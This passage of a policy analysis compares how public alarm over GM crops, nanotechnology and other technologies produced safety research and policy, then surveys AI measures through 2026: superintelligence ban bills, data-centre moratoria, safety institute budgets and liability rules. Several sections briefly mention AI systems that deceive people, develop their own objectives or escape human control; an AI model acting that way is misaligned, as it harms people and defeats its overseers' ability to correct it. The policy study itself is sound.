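Supporters of nanotechnology feared a repeat of the dispute over GM food. In April 2003 Vicki Colvin, a chemist who ran a federally funded centre at Rice University, told a congressional committee that public opinion of GM crops had gone from "wow" to "yuck". She argued that a shortage of publicly available safety data, good or bad, had helped cause the crops' downfall, and she urged Congress to fund research on nanotechnology's risks early. In November 2003 Congress passed a law that imposed no moratorium, authorised the federal nanotechnology research programme and required it to address environmental and ethical concerns.

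From 2005 the initiative reported its spending on environmental, health and safety research separately. The totals here leave out a one-off economic stimulus in 2009.

| Budget year | Environmental, health and safety research | All federal nanotechnology research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $35 million | $1.20 billion | 3% |
| 2006 | $38 million | $1.35 billion | 3% |
| 2007 | $48 million | $1.43 billion | 3% |
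| 2008 | $68 million | $1.55 billion | 4% |
| 2009 | $75 million | $1.70 billion | 4% |
| 2010 | about $90 million | $1.91 billion | 5% |

Safety spending more than doubled in five years, growing faster than the programme as a whole. The true amounts were probably lower than reported, because agencies decided for themselves which projects to count. In 2008 Congress's audit office found that 22 of the 119 projects reported for 2006 were not mainly about risks. Andrew Maynard, a physicist who tracked the spending for a Washington research institute, estimated that only about $11 million went to highly relevant work in 2005. A National Research Council committee also concluded in 2008 that the government's strategy for this research had serious gaps.

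The British government responded to the same worries by commissioning a report from its leading scientific and engineering academies. In 2004 the academies advised against a moratorium and recommended a dedicated research centre costing £5 million to £6 million a year for ten years. The government accepted the advice against a moratorium but did not fund the centre.

The research identified hazards. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues in Britain injected carbon nanotubes, which are tiny hollow fibres of carbon, into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight tubes caused inflammation and scarring similar to the effects of asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. The experiment suggested that manufacturers could reduce the danger by changing the tubes' shape, though it did not show that people would inhale enough of them to be harmed. That year the EPA told American companies that carbon nanotubes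 could count as new chemicals, which makers must report to the agency before producing. In 2010 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health proposed a limit on the amount of nanotubes in the air workers breathe.

Critics argue that fear of public alarm also narrowed what the initiative would study. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s, imagined machines that would build products molecule by molecule. He also warned that self-copying machines might run out of control and consume the living world, a scenario journalists called "grey goo". In a 2004 article, Drexler accused the initiative's leaders of excluding his ideas partly to avoid association with such fears. As a result, in his view, there was money to study the toxicity of particles but almost none to study the long-term dangers that had started much of the alarm.

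The leaders also had a scientific reason. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate and prominent supporter of the initiative, argued that Drexler's machines could not work because chemical reactions need more control than a mechanical arm could provide. He too connected the scientific dispute with public fear, accusing Drexler of frightening children. In 2006 a National Research Council committee found that nobody could yet reliably predict what such machines might achieve, and recommended funding experiments to test the idea.

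## Which conditions separate the cases

Alarm over Bt pollen led American agencies to fund field studies and then act on the results. In Switzerland, alarm led to funding for a larger programme, but politicians kept the moratorium after scientists found no harm. Several researchers have compared technologies to find out why public alarm has such different outcomes. Most of them wanted to explain why governments restrict a technology, so their work is less useful for explaining when governments fund research or act on it.

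### Protest against GM crops

Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) estimates how much protests raised the chance of a restriction on a technology in each of six case studies. The estimates are 30 to 50 percentage points for the European halt on GM approvals and 10 to 30 points for Germany's closure of its nuclear power stations. These are guesses, made after two to five hours of reading per case. Harrison looked for cases in which protest might have helped, so the six cases can't show how often protest fails.

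Harrison studied the GM protests in more depth, reading for 70 to 80 hours and surveying six historians. The trigger events of 1996 and 1997 mattered a great deal because they increased coverage and made its tone more hostile. Protesters also had allies in office, including Green parties. National governments could set their own policies, so campaigners needed to persuade only some of them. EU rules then moved towards the strictest national policies. Supermarkets that dropped GM ingredients strengthened a trend that national bans had already begun.

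A study that Harrison cites gives some support to the point about scattered decisions. In Europe, companies and citizens' groups each succeeded in about 60 per cent of their lobbying, while in the United States companies succeeded in 89 per cent and citizens' groups in 40 per cent.

Harrison has taken part in protests against AI and acknowledges the risk of bias. Still, the findings fit the events of June 1999, when five governments had enough votes to block approvals. The findings explain the halt better than they explain why safety research from those years had so little influence on it.

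### Technologies that people held back from

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. The group has investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* also lists GM crops, but only as a plausible case that the group has not investigated.

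In the geoengineering case, the proposal is to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and could bring benefits a thousand times greater by mid-century. Large countries hesitate because they don't know enough about the risks. Yet most climate scientists oppose the idea, public funders tend to follow their advice, and environmental groups campaign against individual experiments. Since 2010 researchers have tried to run two outdoor experiments, and neither went ahead.

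A Harvard solar geoengineering project planned a test flight in northern Sweden that would release no particles. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, and Swedish environmental groups objected in a public letter, and the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold about a month later. No law forbids such research, as Heninger points out in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, but opponents have brought about something close to a de facto moratorium on safety research. The lack of evidence then becomes a reason not to use the technology. Opponents also have other reasons, including a fear that governments would stop cutting emissions if they expected a technical fix.

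The same problem developed more slowly in nuclear power. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, safety oversight raised the cost of building American plants about tenfold. With fewer plants under construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

The vaccine trials suggest why officials may ignore a reassuring study. Ethics boards take the blame if they approve a trial that goes badly, but get little credit for one that goes well and no blame for lives lost through delay. A minister deciding whether to approve a new crop has similar reasons for caution.

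The AI Impacts summary acknowledges that its author is less sure than the text sounds. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming and asking others for examples of restraint, so it has no comparison set of technologies that people feared but used anyway.

### Rules after disasters

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. In the concluding chapter, the editors explain that they studied how rules change after a crisis, not whether they do, and chose cases in which some change had usually followed.

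Wiener (2014, *Recalibrating Risk*) listed ways governments respond to crises, including closer monitoring, stricter standards, heavier liability, reorganised agencies and funding for research on new technology. His examples did not include a ban, although Italy had banned nuclear power. Balleisen (2014, *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*) distinguished significant changes from cosmetic ones. He expected significant change when the harm was severe, when crises recurred, when people felt the same thing could happen to them, and when the government had already worked on reforms that others had blocked.

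That last condition fits the GM dispute well. The European ministers who declared their opposition in June 1999 were already meeting to revise the law, and alarm gave them a reason to make it stricter. Alarm may help research plans in the same way, since officials can fund an existing plan sooner than they can write a new one. The book's editors recommend permanent expert agencies that investigate the causes of a crisis and propose changes. Without such preparation, assessing the causes and writing the rules often takes a decade or more.

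Oil spills and reactor accidents also leave investigators evidence to examine. Alarm about a new technology often begins before anyone has been hurt, so researchers have to look for a harm that may not exist.

### Europe and the United States

*The Politics of Precaution* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) summarises the political scientist David Vogel's book comparing European and American regulation. From 1960 to 1990 the United States usually had the stricter rules on health, safety and the environment, and after about 1990 the EU did. Vogel attributes the change to three related causes. European voters demanded protection more often, and politicians of the right as well as the left were willing to provide it. European officials worried more about approving something harmful, while American officials worried more about restricting something safe.

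Other researchers doubted that the shift was real. Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, had already tested an earlier version of Vogel's claim. They drew 100 risks at random from 2,878 they had compiled from published lists, and scored how strictly Europe and the United States regulated each one in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference on average, and only modest evidence of a shift towards greater European caution after 1990.

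Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) reported in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* that only 5 per cent of the sampled risks showed the full reversal Vogel described. For about a third, Europe and the United States had been equally strict throughout. Europe had become more cautious about GM food, and the United States about mad cow disease and tobacco. They also disputed one of Vogel's causes, because American officials had begun weighing the costs and benefits of new rules at least a decade before 1990. They attributed the pattern mostly to particular crises and the people and institutions involved in each.

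Random selection avoids studying only famous disputes. But it gives an obscure risk the same weight as GM crops, and Vogel was studying the disputes that had aroused the public. Both findings could be true if Europe was no more cautious in general but reacted more strongly in a few prominent cases. Either way, general European caution can't explain why British ministers acted on their farm trials while Swiss politicians set aside their programme's findings.

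### Research, answers and policy

Accounts of these disputes often merge three questions: whether alarm led to funding for safety research, whether that research answered what people were asking, and whether policy followed the findings.

| Case | Did alarm pay for safety research? | Did the research answer the question? | Did policy follow the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU halt on GM approvals | Probably increased it | Yes on the method's general safety, no on labels and choice | No, approvals waited for new laws |
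| British farm trials of GM crops | Yes | Yes, on farmland wildlife | Yes |
| Swiss GM moratorium | Yes | Partly, with small plots and no new health experiments | No |
| German GM liability rules | No | Trials showed how far pollen spread | Partly, with much wider distances |
| US limits on embryonic stem cell funding | No, only substitute research | The objection was not about safety | Does not apply |
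| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes on laboratory accidents, no on misuse | Yes, though the first easing came before the main results |
| Bt maize and monarchs | Yes | Yes on pollen | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| US whooping cough vaccine | Yes | Partly, with permanent injury left open | Yes |

Public alarm led to funding for safety research in seven of the nine cases. That proportion is not a reliable estimate of how often this happens in general, since some of these cases are well known because research followed. But the cases show that a halt and research funding can easily go together.

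The research usually answered only part of the question, and public alarm sometimes hindered it. *GMO case in France* (2020) attributes the "insurmountable difficulties" in testing GM crops there to intimidation by opponents and shifting government positions. *We stand in the Luddite legacy*, an analysis of protests between 1996 and 2016, finds that activists in Britain destroyed more crops after the government licensed the farm trials. It concludes that they mostly did so where crops were within reach, so trials meant to inform the dispute also gave them targets.

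It is hardest to tell whether policy follows research when the findings support the public alarm. When British ministers opposed GM beet and oilseed rape, their position matched both the trial results and the campaigners' demands. Reassuring findings are a better test. The NIH and the EPA acted on them, as the British government did for maize, but the Swiss parliament and most European ministers did not.

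### The conditions one by one

The next table compares the same cases on conditions that might explain these differences. The entries are rough judgements. The table omits trust in the regulator because the cases have no comparable measurements of it.

| Case | People feared a measurable harm | Research body and plan ready | Scientists raised the alarm | Users saw a benefit | Few could block a decision | End date and test for lifting | Money came with the rule |
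|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU halt | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Legal test only | No |
| British farm trials | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swiss moratorium | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Date only | Yes |
| German liability | Yes, lost sales | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| US stem cell limits | No | For substitutes | No | Hoped for | Yes | No | For substitutes |
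| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bt maize | Yes | Yes | Yes | Farmers did | Yes | No halt | No rule |
| Nanotechnology | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No halt | Yes |
| US vaccine | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No halt | Partly |

In all seven cases where alarm led to funding for safety research, people's fears were at least partly about a measurable harm. The one clearly moral dispute, over embryonic stem cells, led to funding for substitutes instead. The German liability case fits this pattern worst, since farmers feared lost sales, which are easy to measure, but their alarm led to no funding for safety research. Policy also doesn't always follow the findings, even when the harm is measurable. Swiss scientists found no damage, but farmers still had little reason to want the crops.

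Spending on safety research corresponds most closely to whether a research body and a plan were already in place. All seven cases that produced such research had at least part of this, while the German liability law came without a research plan and the stem cell rule supported only substitutes. Preparation also makes funding faster. The Swiss government could launch its programme five days after the vote because the science foundation already existed. Preparation is a poorer guide to policy, and the EU is the worst fit. It was funding safety research long before the halt, yet the results barely affected ministers' votes. To influence policy, an established programme needs some route into the decision as well as a budget.

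Scientists who raise an alarm can often name the experiments that would test it, as biologists did in 1974 with recombinant DNA. But parents and a television documentary started the alarm about the whooping cough vaccine, and safety research still followed. Scientists' worries can also hinder research, because most geoengineering experiments would need approval or money from a profession that largely opposes them.

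Trust in the regulator probably matters, but the evidence is thin. Vogel argues that Europeans had seen a series of failures they blamed on weak rules, and mad cow disease was fresh in their minds when GM soya arrived. Cambridge, Massachusetts, fits this explanation worst, because many residents distrusted the federal rules on recombinant DNA, yet the local review board let the work continue. People who distrust one authority may still accept the findings of another they helped set up.

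A reassuring study is more likely to change minds when people can see the technology's benefits. A Sentience Institute case study of GM foods found that support for medical biotechnology was consistently higher than support for food biotechnology. In the United States, farmers were already growing Bt maize when the monarch studies began, and biologists were eager to splice genes. In Europe, hardly anyone outside the industry would miss a GM crop, so a study is less likely to change the decision, as in the invented example of a government's choice. The stem cell dispute fits this pattern worst, because the president limited funding even though patients hoped for a great deal from the research. Larger benefits may not persuade people who think an act is wrong.

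In all four cases where policy clearly followed the research, one government or agency could make the main decision. In the EU, by contrast, five of the fifteen governments could hold up an approval, and in Switzerland campaigners could always threaten another national vote. This supports Harrison's point about scattered decisions. It is also compatible with Sandberg's conclusion that bans work when a single authority decides, because many vetoes make it hard to approve a product, while a single authority makes it easier to enforce a prohibition. The stem cell limits are the exception again. One president imposed them and another removed the main one, and no safety study settled either decision. Concentrated power lets policy change quickly in response to good research, but also for any other reason.

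An end date forces officials to decide whether to continue a policy, but it doesn't determine their decision. The Swiss moratorium would have lapsed without action by parliament, which extended it. The American approvals for Bt maize would also have lapsed in 2001, but the EPA renewed them. A stated test for lifting restrictions matters more than an end date. Britain came closest to a research-based test when it agreed to wait for trials of particular crops. Some European governments had set a legal test, demanding laws on labelling and tracing, and approvals resumed once those laws existed. Recombinant DNA fits this pattern worst, because the NIH eased its rules step by step even though they had neither an expiry date nor a test for relaxing them.

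Attaching money to the rule gives researchers a budget and a timetable, as in Switzerland. Alarm can also produce useful research without a new rule, as it did with Bt maize, where the studies finished before the EPA had to decide. The vaccine law ordered research but gave it no share of the levy.

### Few cases and famous ones

Reassuring findings seem to have changed policy most readily when one body could decide and people with some influence wanted to use the technology. This pattern comes from the same nine cases, so they can't also confirm it. Eight conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and nine cases can show at most nine of those combinations. Several conditions also change together. The EU differed from the United States in its voting rules, its recent food scares and its shoppers' views, so comparing these cases can't show how much each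 contributed.

The cases are also not independent. Four concern GM crops in neighbouring countries at about the same time, with the same companies and many of the same campaigners. Supporters of nanotechnology asked for risk research partly to avoid repeating the GM dispute, so that dispute was partly a cause of the nanotechnology case.

Well-known cases are also a skewed sample, because an alarm that faded without a ban or a research programme leaves little for historians to study. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has compiled about 160 candidate cases of delayed or abandoned technologies, many of which still need proper investigation. Even if complete, the list would include only technologies that people had held back.

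Researchers could run a better test by sampling at random, as Hammitt and his colleagues did. They could list public alarms regardless of how they ended, draw the sample from that list, and record for each alarm whether anyone paid for safety research and what became of the findings.

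## What alarm about AI has produced so far

Alarm about artificial intelligence (AI) continues, but nearly four years of bills, votes and budgets can already be examined. In March 2023, more than 1,000 business leaders, scientists and researchers signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

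Legislators have since proposed much broader halts than any they have passed. The bans and limits that have taken effect mostly concern sexual images and local building projects. Governments have also funded some safety research, mainly through institutes they set up in 2023.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would forbid systems that outperform people in most domains or tasks, and systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Offenders could face up to 20 years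 in prison.

The bill combines this ban with a moratorium on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. GPT-4 probably passed that threshold in 2023, so the moratorium would cover the leading companies' main work. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced systems and get approval before releasing them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

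The moratorium therefore has a condition for lifting it, but the condition is administrative, much like the European governments' demand for new GM laws. Officials could meet it without learning anything about whether the systems were safe. The ban on superintelligence has no end date. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had instead called for a prohibition that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, along with strong public support, so safety research could help end it.

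*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders and Casar published before the bill, lists a ban, a pause, a regulator and penalties, but no research funding. The regulator, a new department, would have a scientific and technical advisory board.

The bill would also cover systems that are not superintelligent. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), points out that it would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. These include the ability to automate AI research, deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify itself. The sponsors have said that current models can hack into computers and automate research, so by their own account the bill would outlaw AI already in use.

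A ban on possession could also affect safety researchers. A laboratory that kept a deceptive model to study deception would seem to break the rule unless it had an exemption. Swiss lawmakers avoided this problem with GM crops by leaving field trials legal.

### The argument for halting development first

Supporters argue that companies are making AI more powerful faster than anyone is learning to control it. Sanders compared the situation to a car speeding towards a cliff, where slowing down a little is not enough and the driver has to brake. He called it irresponsible to let companies build more advanced products when their own leaders admit they are losing control. Casar said that no other industry sets its own limits according to how much risk it is willing to take.

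Some people building the technology agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill and called superintelligence a gamble that could turn out very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

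The case for a halt depends on how quickly safety research progresses compared with AI development. Suppose, for illustration, that controlling a dangerous system requires ten units of safety research, that scientists complete one unit a year, and that companies will build the system in four years. Scientists will have completed four units by then. They could finish in time if they worked two and a half times as fast, or if governments halted development for six years while safety work continued.

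Now suppose AI starts doing much of the research and companies need only two years. If safety work stays at one unit a year, the halt would have to last eight years. If AI speeds up safety work just as much, scientists still complete four units and the gap is no worse than before. The argument for a halt is therefore stronger if AI helps developers more than it helps safety researchers.

There is some evidence that AI progress has accelerated. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. Reason reported that METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development. The estimate does not show whether safety research also sped up.

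### Objections to a ban

The technology policy think tank ITIF (2026) called a ban "a profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar answered this kind of concern by saying that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. The two sides disagree partly about whether those breakthroughs need the most advanced systems.

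A second objection is that a halt could slow safety research too, since researchers learn about advanced systems by testing them. In the invented example, if safety work went at half speed during the halt, the six years would become twelve. The National Academies committee faced a similar limit when it reviewed GM crops. AI researchers could still study existing models during a halt, so the size of the slowdown depends on how closely those models resemble the ones people fear.

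Others accept a pause but reject this bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, writes that a pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary while people work out better regulation and ways to control AI, but he opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns on AI risks, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

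The objection to acting alone is that other countries would continue. That September, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, but the American pause would not depend on them. Pausing before other countries agree will seem more dangerous to people who think China is close behind than to people who think superintelligence would be uncontrollable whoever built it.

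The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree even on milder rules. Casar has suggested a narrower bill against AI that designs better AI, and thinks some Republicans might support it.

### Data centres

Sanders had already tried to halt construction of the data centres where companies train and run AI. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez joined him in announcing it. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by his office, describes the bill as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The bill would stop companies building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed further laws and expressly ended the moratorium.

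One of those laws would have to give the government power to review AI products for safety before release. The other conditions are that workers share in the gains from AI, and that new data centres do not raise household electricity bills, worsen climate change, receive subsidies or get built without local consent and union jobs. The energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on each centre's water use, noise, wages and other effects, but would not be required to report what the AI running there can do.

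Sanders's evidence for the bill is similarly mixed. He opens by quoting ten warnings from business leaders and scientists, six of which are about machines replacing workers. Only Hinton estimates the chance of AI wiping out humanity, at 10 to 20 per cent.

The bill would forbid exports of computer hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, to deter companies from building elsewhere. It offers no money for safety research. As of May 2026 it had not advanced since its introduction, according to congress.wiki, a website that tracks legislation.

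Local campaigns have been far more successful. On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B, a news organisation, reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution. The opposition crosses party lines. Axios noted that both Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, oppose data centres.

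### Europe's ban on "nudification" apps

The EU's newest AI ban is much narrower. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has prohibited apps that make fake nude images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. The trigger came at the start of that year, when people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of women and children. The US Congress had already made it a crime in 2025 to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made by AI.

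Legislators could establish that these images hurt people without a research programme, because there were already victims. A ban also had little downside, since it removed only one use of the technology. European ministers deciding on GM food, by contrast, had no victims to point to, and each approval covered a whole product.

The same amendment to the EU's AI Act postponed its rules on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Alarm over one visible harm produced a quick ban, while industry and governments won more time on the broader rules.

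### Public money for safety research

Britain was the first country to put substantial public money into a government body for AI safety. In April 2023, a month after the open letter, it announced £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind chatbots. Alarm was only part of the reason, because ministers wanted to build national expertise as well as make the models safe. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. By then it had about £66 million a year to test advanced models and study their dangers.

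The United States also announced an institute in November 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For the 2026 budget year, Congress directed up to $10 million to the Center, out of at least $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement, according to Federal Budget IQ.

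Gates and Szakal (2026) report in *NIST Budget Update* that the administration has asked to raise the Center's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. They justify the increase mainly as a way to speed up American innovation and secure the country's "technological and marketplace dominance". The plan includes risk assessment research, in the form of testing models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but competition with China seems to have been a stronger justification than public alarm. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory funding from $844 million to $729 million, and the House of Representatives proposed $725 million. Congress was still working on the budget in June 2026.

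| Programme | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | up to $10 million | 2026 |
| The same Center, as requested | $28 million | 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | about £66 million (nearly $90 million) | One year, as of 2025 |
| UK-led Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | Several years of grants |

These two institutes do similar work, so their yearly budgets are the fairest comparison. Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States does, with a fifth of the population. American spending on nanotechnology safety, which reached about $90 million in 2010, was also far more than the American institute receives. But that figure covered every federal agency, and other parts of the US government also pay for AI safety work. The National Science Foundation, for example, announced a $20 million programme in 2023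 with the charity Open Philanthropy.

The Alignment Project funds research meant to reduce AI's hazards by making AI systems reliably follow human intentions, a goal known as alignment. The British institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from several partners. By February 2026 it had £27 million and had chosen 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the money, so critics could be suspicious of the project for the same reason they were suspicious of EU research on GM crops, which had links to industry. But a public body runs the competition, and much of the work is mathematics and computer science that other researchers can check.

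Charities were funding AI safety before the public alarm. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had done so since the 2010s, and in 2025 it offered $40 million in a single call for technical projects. Companies rarely publish comparable figures. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence, but it dissolved the team responsible within a year. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share. Promises made during public alarm are hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can check the spending.

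### Research bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to test AI before regulating it. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department within 90 days. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, the programme would run standardised and classified tests, including attempts to defeat a model's safeguards. The department would also help develop ways to contain dangerous systems and advise Congress on superintelligence and loss of human control. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

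The act's stated purpose is to base regulatory decisions on "empirical testing", according to the bill text on congress.wiki. It therefore gives research a way to influence policy, which most European research on GM crops lacked. But Congress would still have to act on the results, and a legislature can easily disregard research it has asked for, as Swiss politicians did.

*The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the office of Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, describes another bill, which would address the possibility that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives. Sherman contrasts the trillions going into more powerful AI with what he calls "virtually no research" on preventing it from developing its own ambitions. The British grants fund some such research, but the imbalance he describes is real.

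*Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, describes a broader Republican proposal. The proposal's first part covers the most advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and independent organisations that would verify developers' safety measures. Such checks can produce useful evidence about individual models, but they are not grants for research on how to make models safer.

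Congress has passed none of these bills. States have gone further, though they have required disclosure rather than funded research. In 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar one. These reports could help researchers, as reports of vaccine injuries did, if somebody pays for the follow-up studies.

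### Liability for damage caused by AI

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI. It would have helped victims obtain evidence from the makers of high-risk systems and allowed courts to presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had caused the damage. In 2025 the Commission withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

The EU's separate, revised product liability rules survived, and member countries must apply them from 9 December 2026. The rules treat software, including AI, as a product and impose strict liability for defects that kill or injure people or damage their property. A company can generally escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This makes independent safety research more important, because the defence is much harder to use once scientists have discovered a danger.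 The defence also gives companies little reason to pay for research into dangers nobody understands.

In the United States, Senators Hawley and Dick Durbin proposed in 2025 to treat AI systems as products, so that injured people could sue over defects under federal law. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would instead give developers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. Neither proposal is law, but families have sued chatbot companies under existing state law, mostly over the suicides or self-harm of teenagers.

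Lawsuits can make a company pay for such injuries, but a company can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or leaves nobody to sue. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer was running a much larger risk. If releasing a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of $1 trillion in damage that the company could never repay, the expected cost is $1 million. If the release also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that reaches court, the court would have to add $1 billion to the award for that accident, since a thousandth of $1 billion is $1 million.

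The developer would then have a financial reason to spend up to about $1 million on removing the larger risk, through research or delay. But the court needs an estimate of the one-in-a-million chance, and nobody has a reliable one for advanced AI. Weil's scheme would work best if safety researchers had already measured the risk.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, so the company's safety researchers could keep working.

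Anthropic's training delay resembles the biologists' voluntary halt of 1974 but is much weaker, because Anthropic stopped alone while its competitors were free to continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

Amodei has also asked for legislation to slow the whole industry. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts and lawmakers thought his plan would still allow dangerous progress. Casar insisted on a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". A legal slowdown would bind rivals, which a halt by one company would not, but they may suspect that a leading company wants rules that suit it.

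### Which dangers the measures address

Safety researchers who study advanced AI worry most about people losing control of it or using it to kill on a large scale. Those dangers appear in the proposals, but most of the binding restrictions deal with other issues.

| Measure | Main dangers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of control, weapons | Bill |
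| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Loss of control, national security, jobs | Bill |
| Federal moratorium on data centres | Jobs, power bills, environment, unsafe products | Bill |
| Local votes on data centres | Power bills, water, pollution | Voters mostly chose restrictions |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Sexual abuse through images | In force |
| EU product liability rules | Injury and damage from defective products | Apply from 9 December |
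| British and American institutes | Misuse, security, loss of control | Funded |

Even the minor federal bills mostly address immediate grievances. The law firm Steptoe's list (2026) includes one bill to help copyright owners find out whether companies trained AI on their work and another against scam advertisements.

The nearer problems are easier to act on. People can see a pylon or a fake nude photograph, so they don't have to wait for a study. A town's council or voters can often decide alone, while a national ban needs both chambers of Congress and normally the president. In the earlier cases too, policy changed most readily when one body could decide.

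Voters who oppose data centres are not necessarily confused about the dangers of AI. Higher electricity bills and polluted air are real harms, and people may reasonably oppose a data centre because of them without having any view on superintelligence. Some may also oppose it because they distrust the technology and have no other chance to vote on AI. Local ballot results do not show which of these motives voters had.

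Limiting data centres might still reduce the danger that safety researchers describe, because companies need enormous computing power to train advanced models. But a company that loses a vote in one town can try another. It can also meet many of the objections by building its own power supply, recycling its cooling water and hiring union labour, and then train the same model there.

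## How warnings about AI change what people ask for

Americans who voted on data centres in November 2026 could only accept or reject limits on building. Pollsters can offer more options, such as a pause, a ban or compulsory safety tests. Researchers can also show people different warnings about AI and see whether their answers change.

### What Americans told pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In February, 63 per cent of adults said so, while 19 per cent thought the pace was about right, 2 per cent thought it too slow and 16 per cent were unsure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). In late September, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and 64 per cent chose "too fast". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay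 and Sanders, 2026) reports that another 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent too slow.

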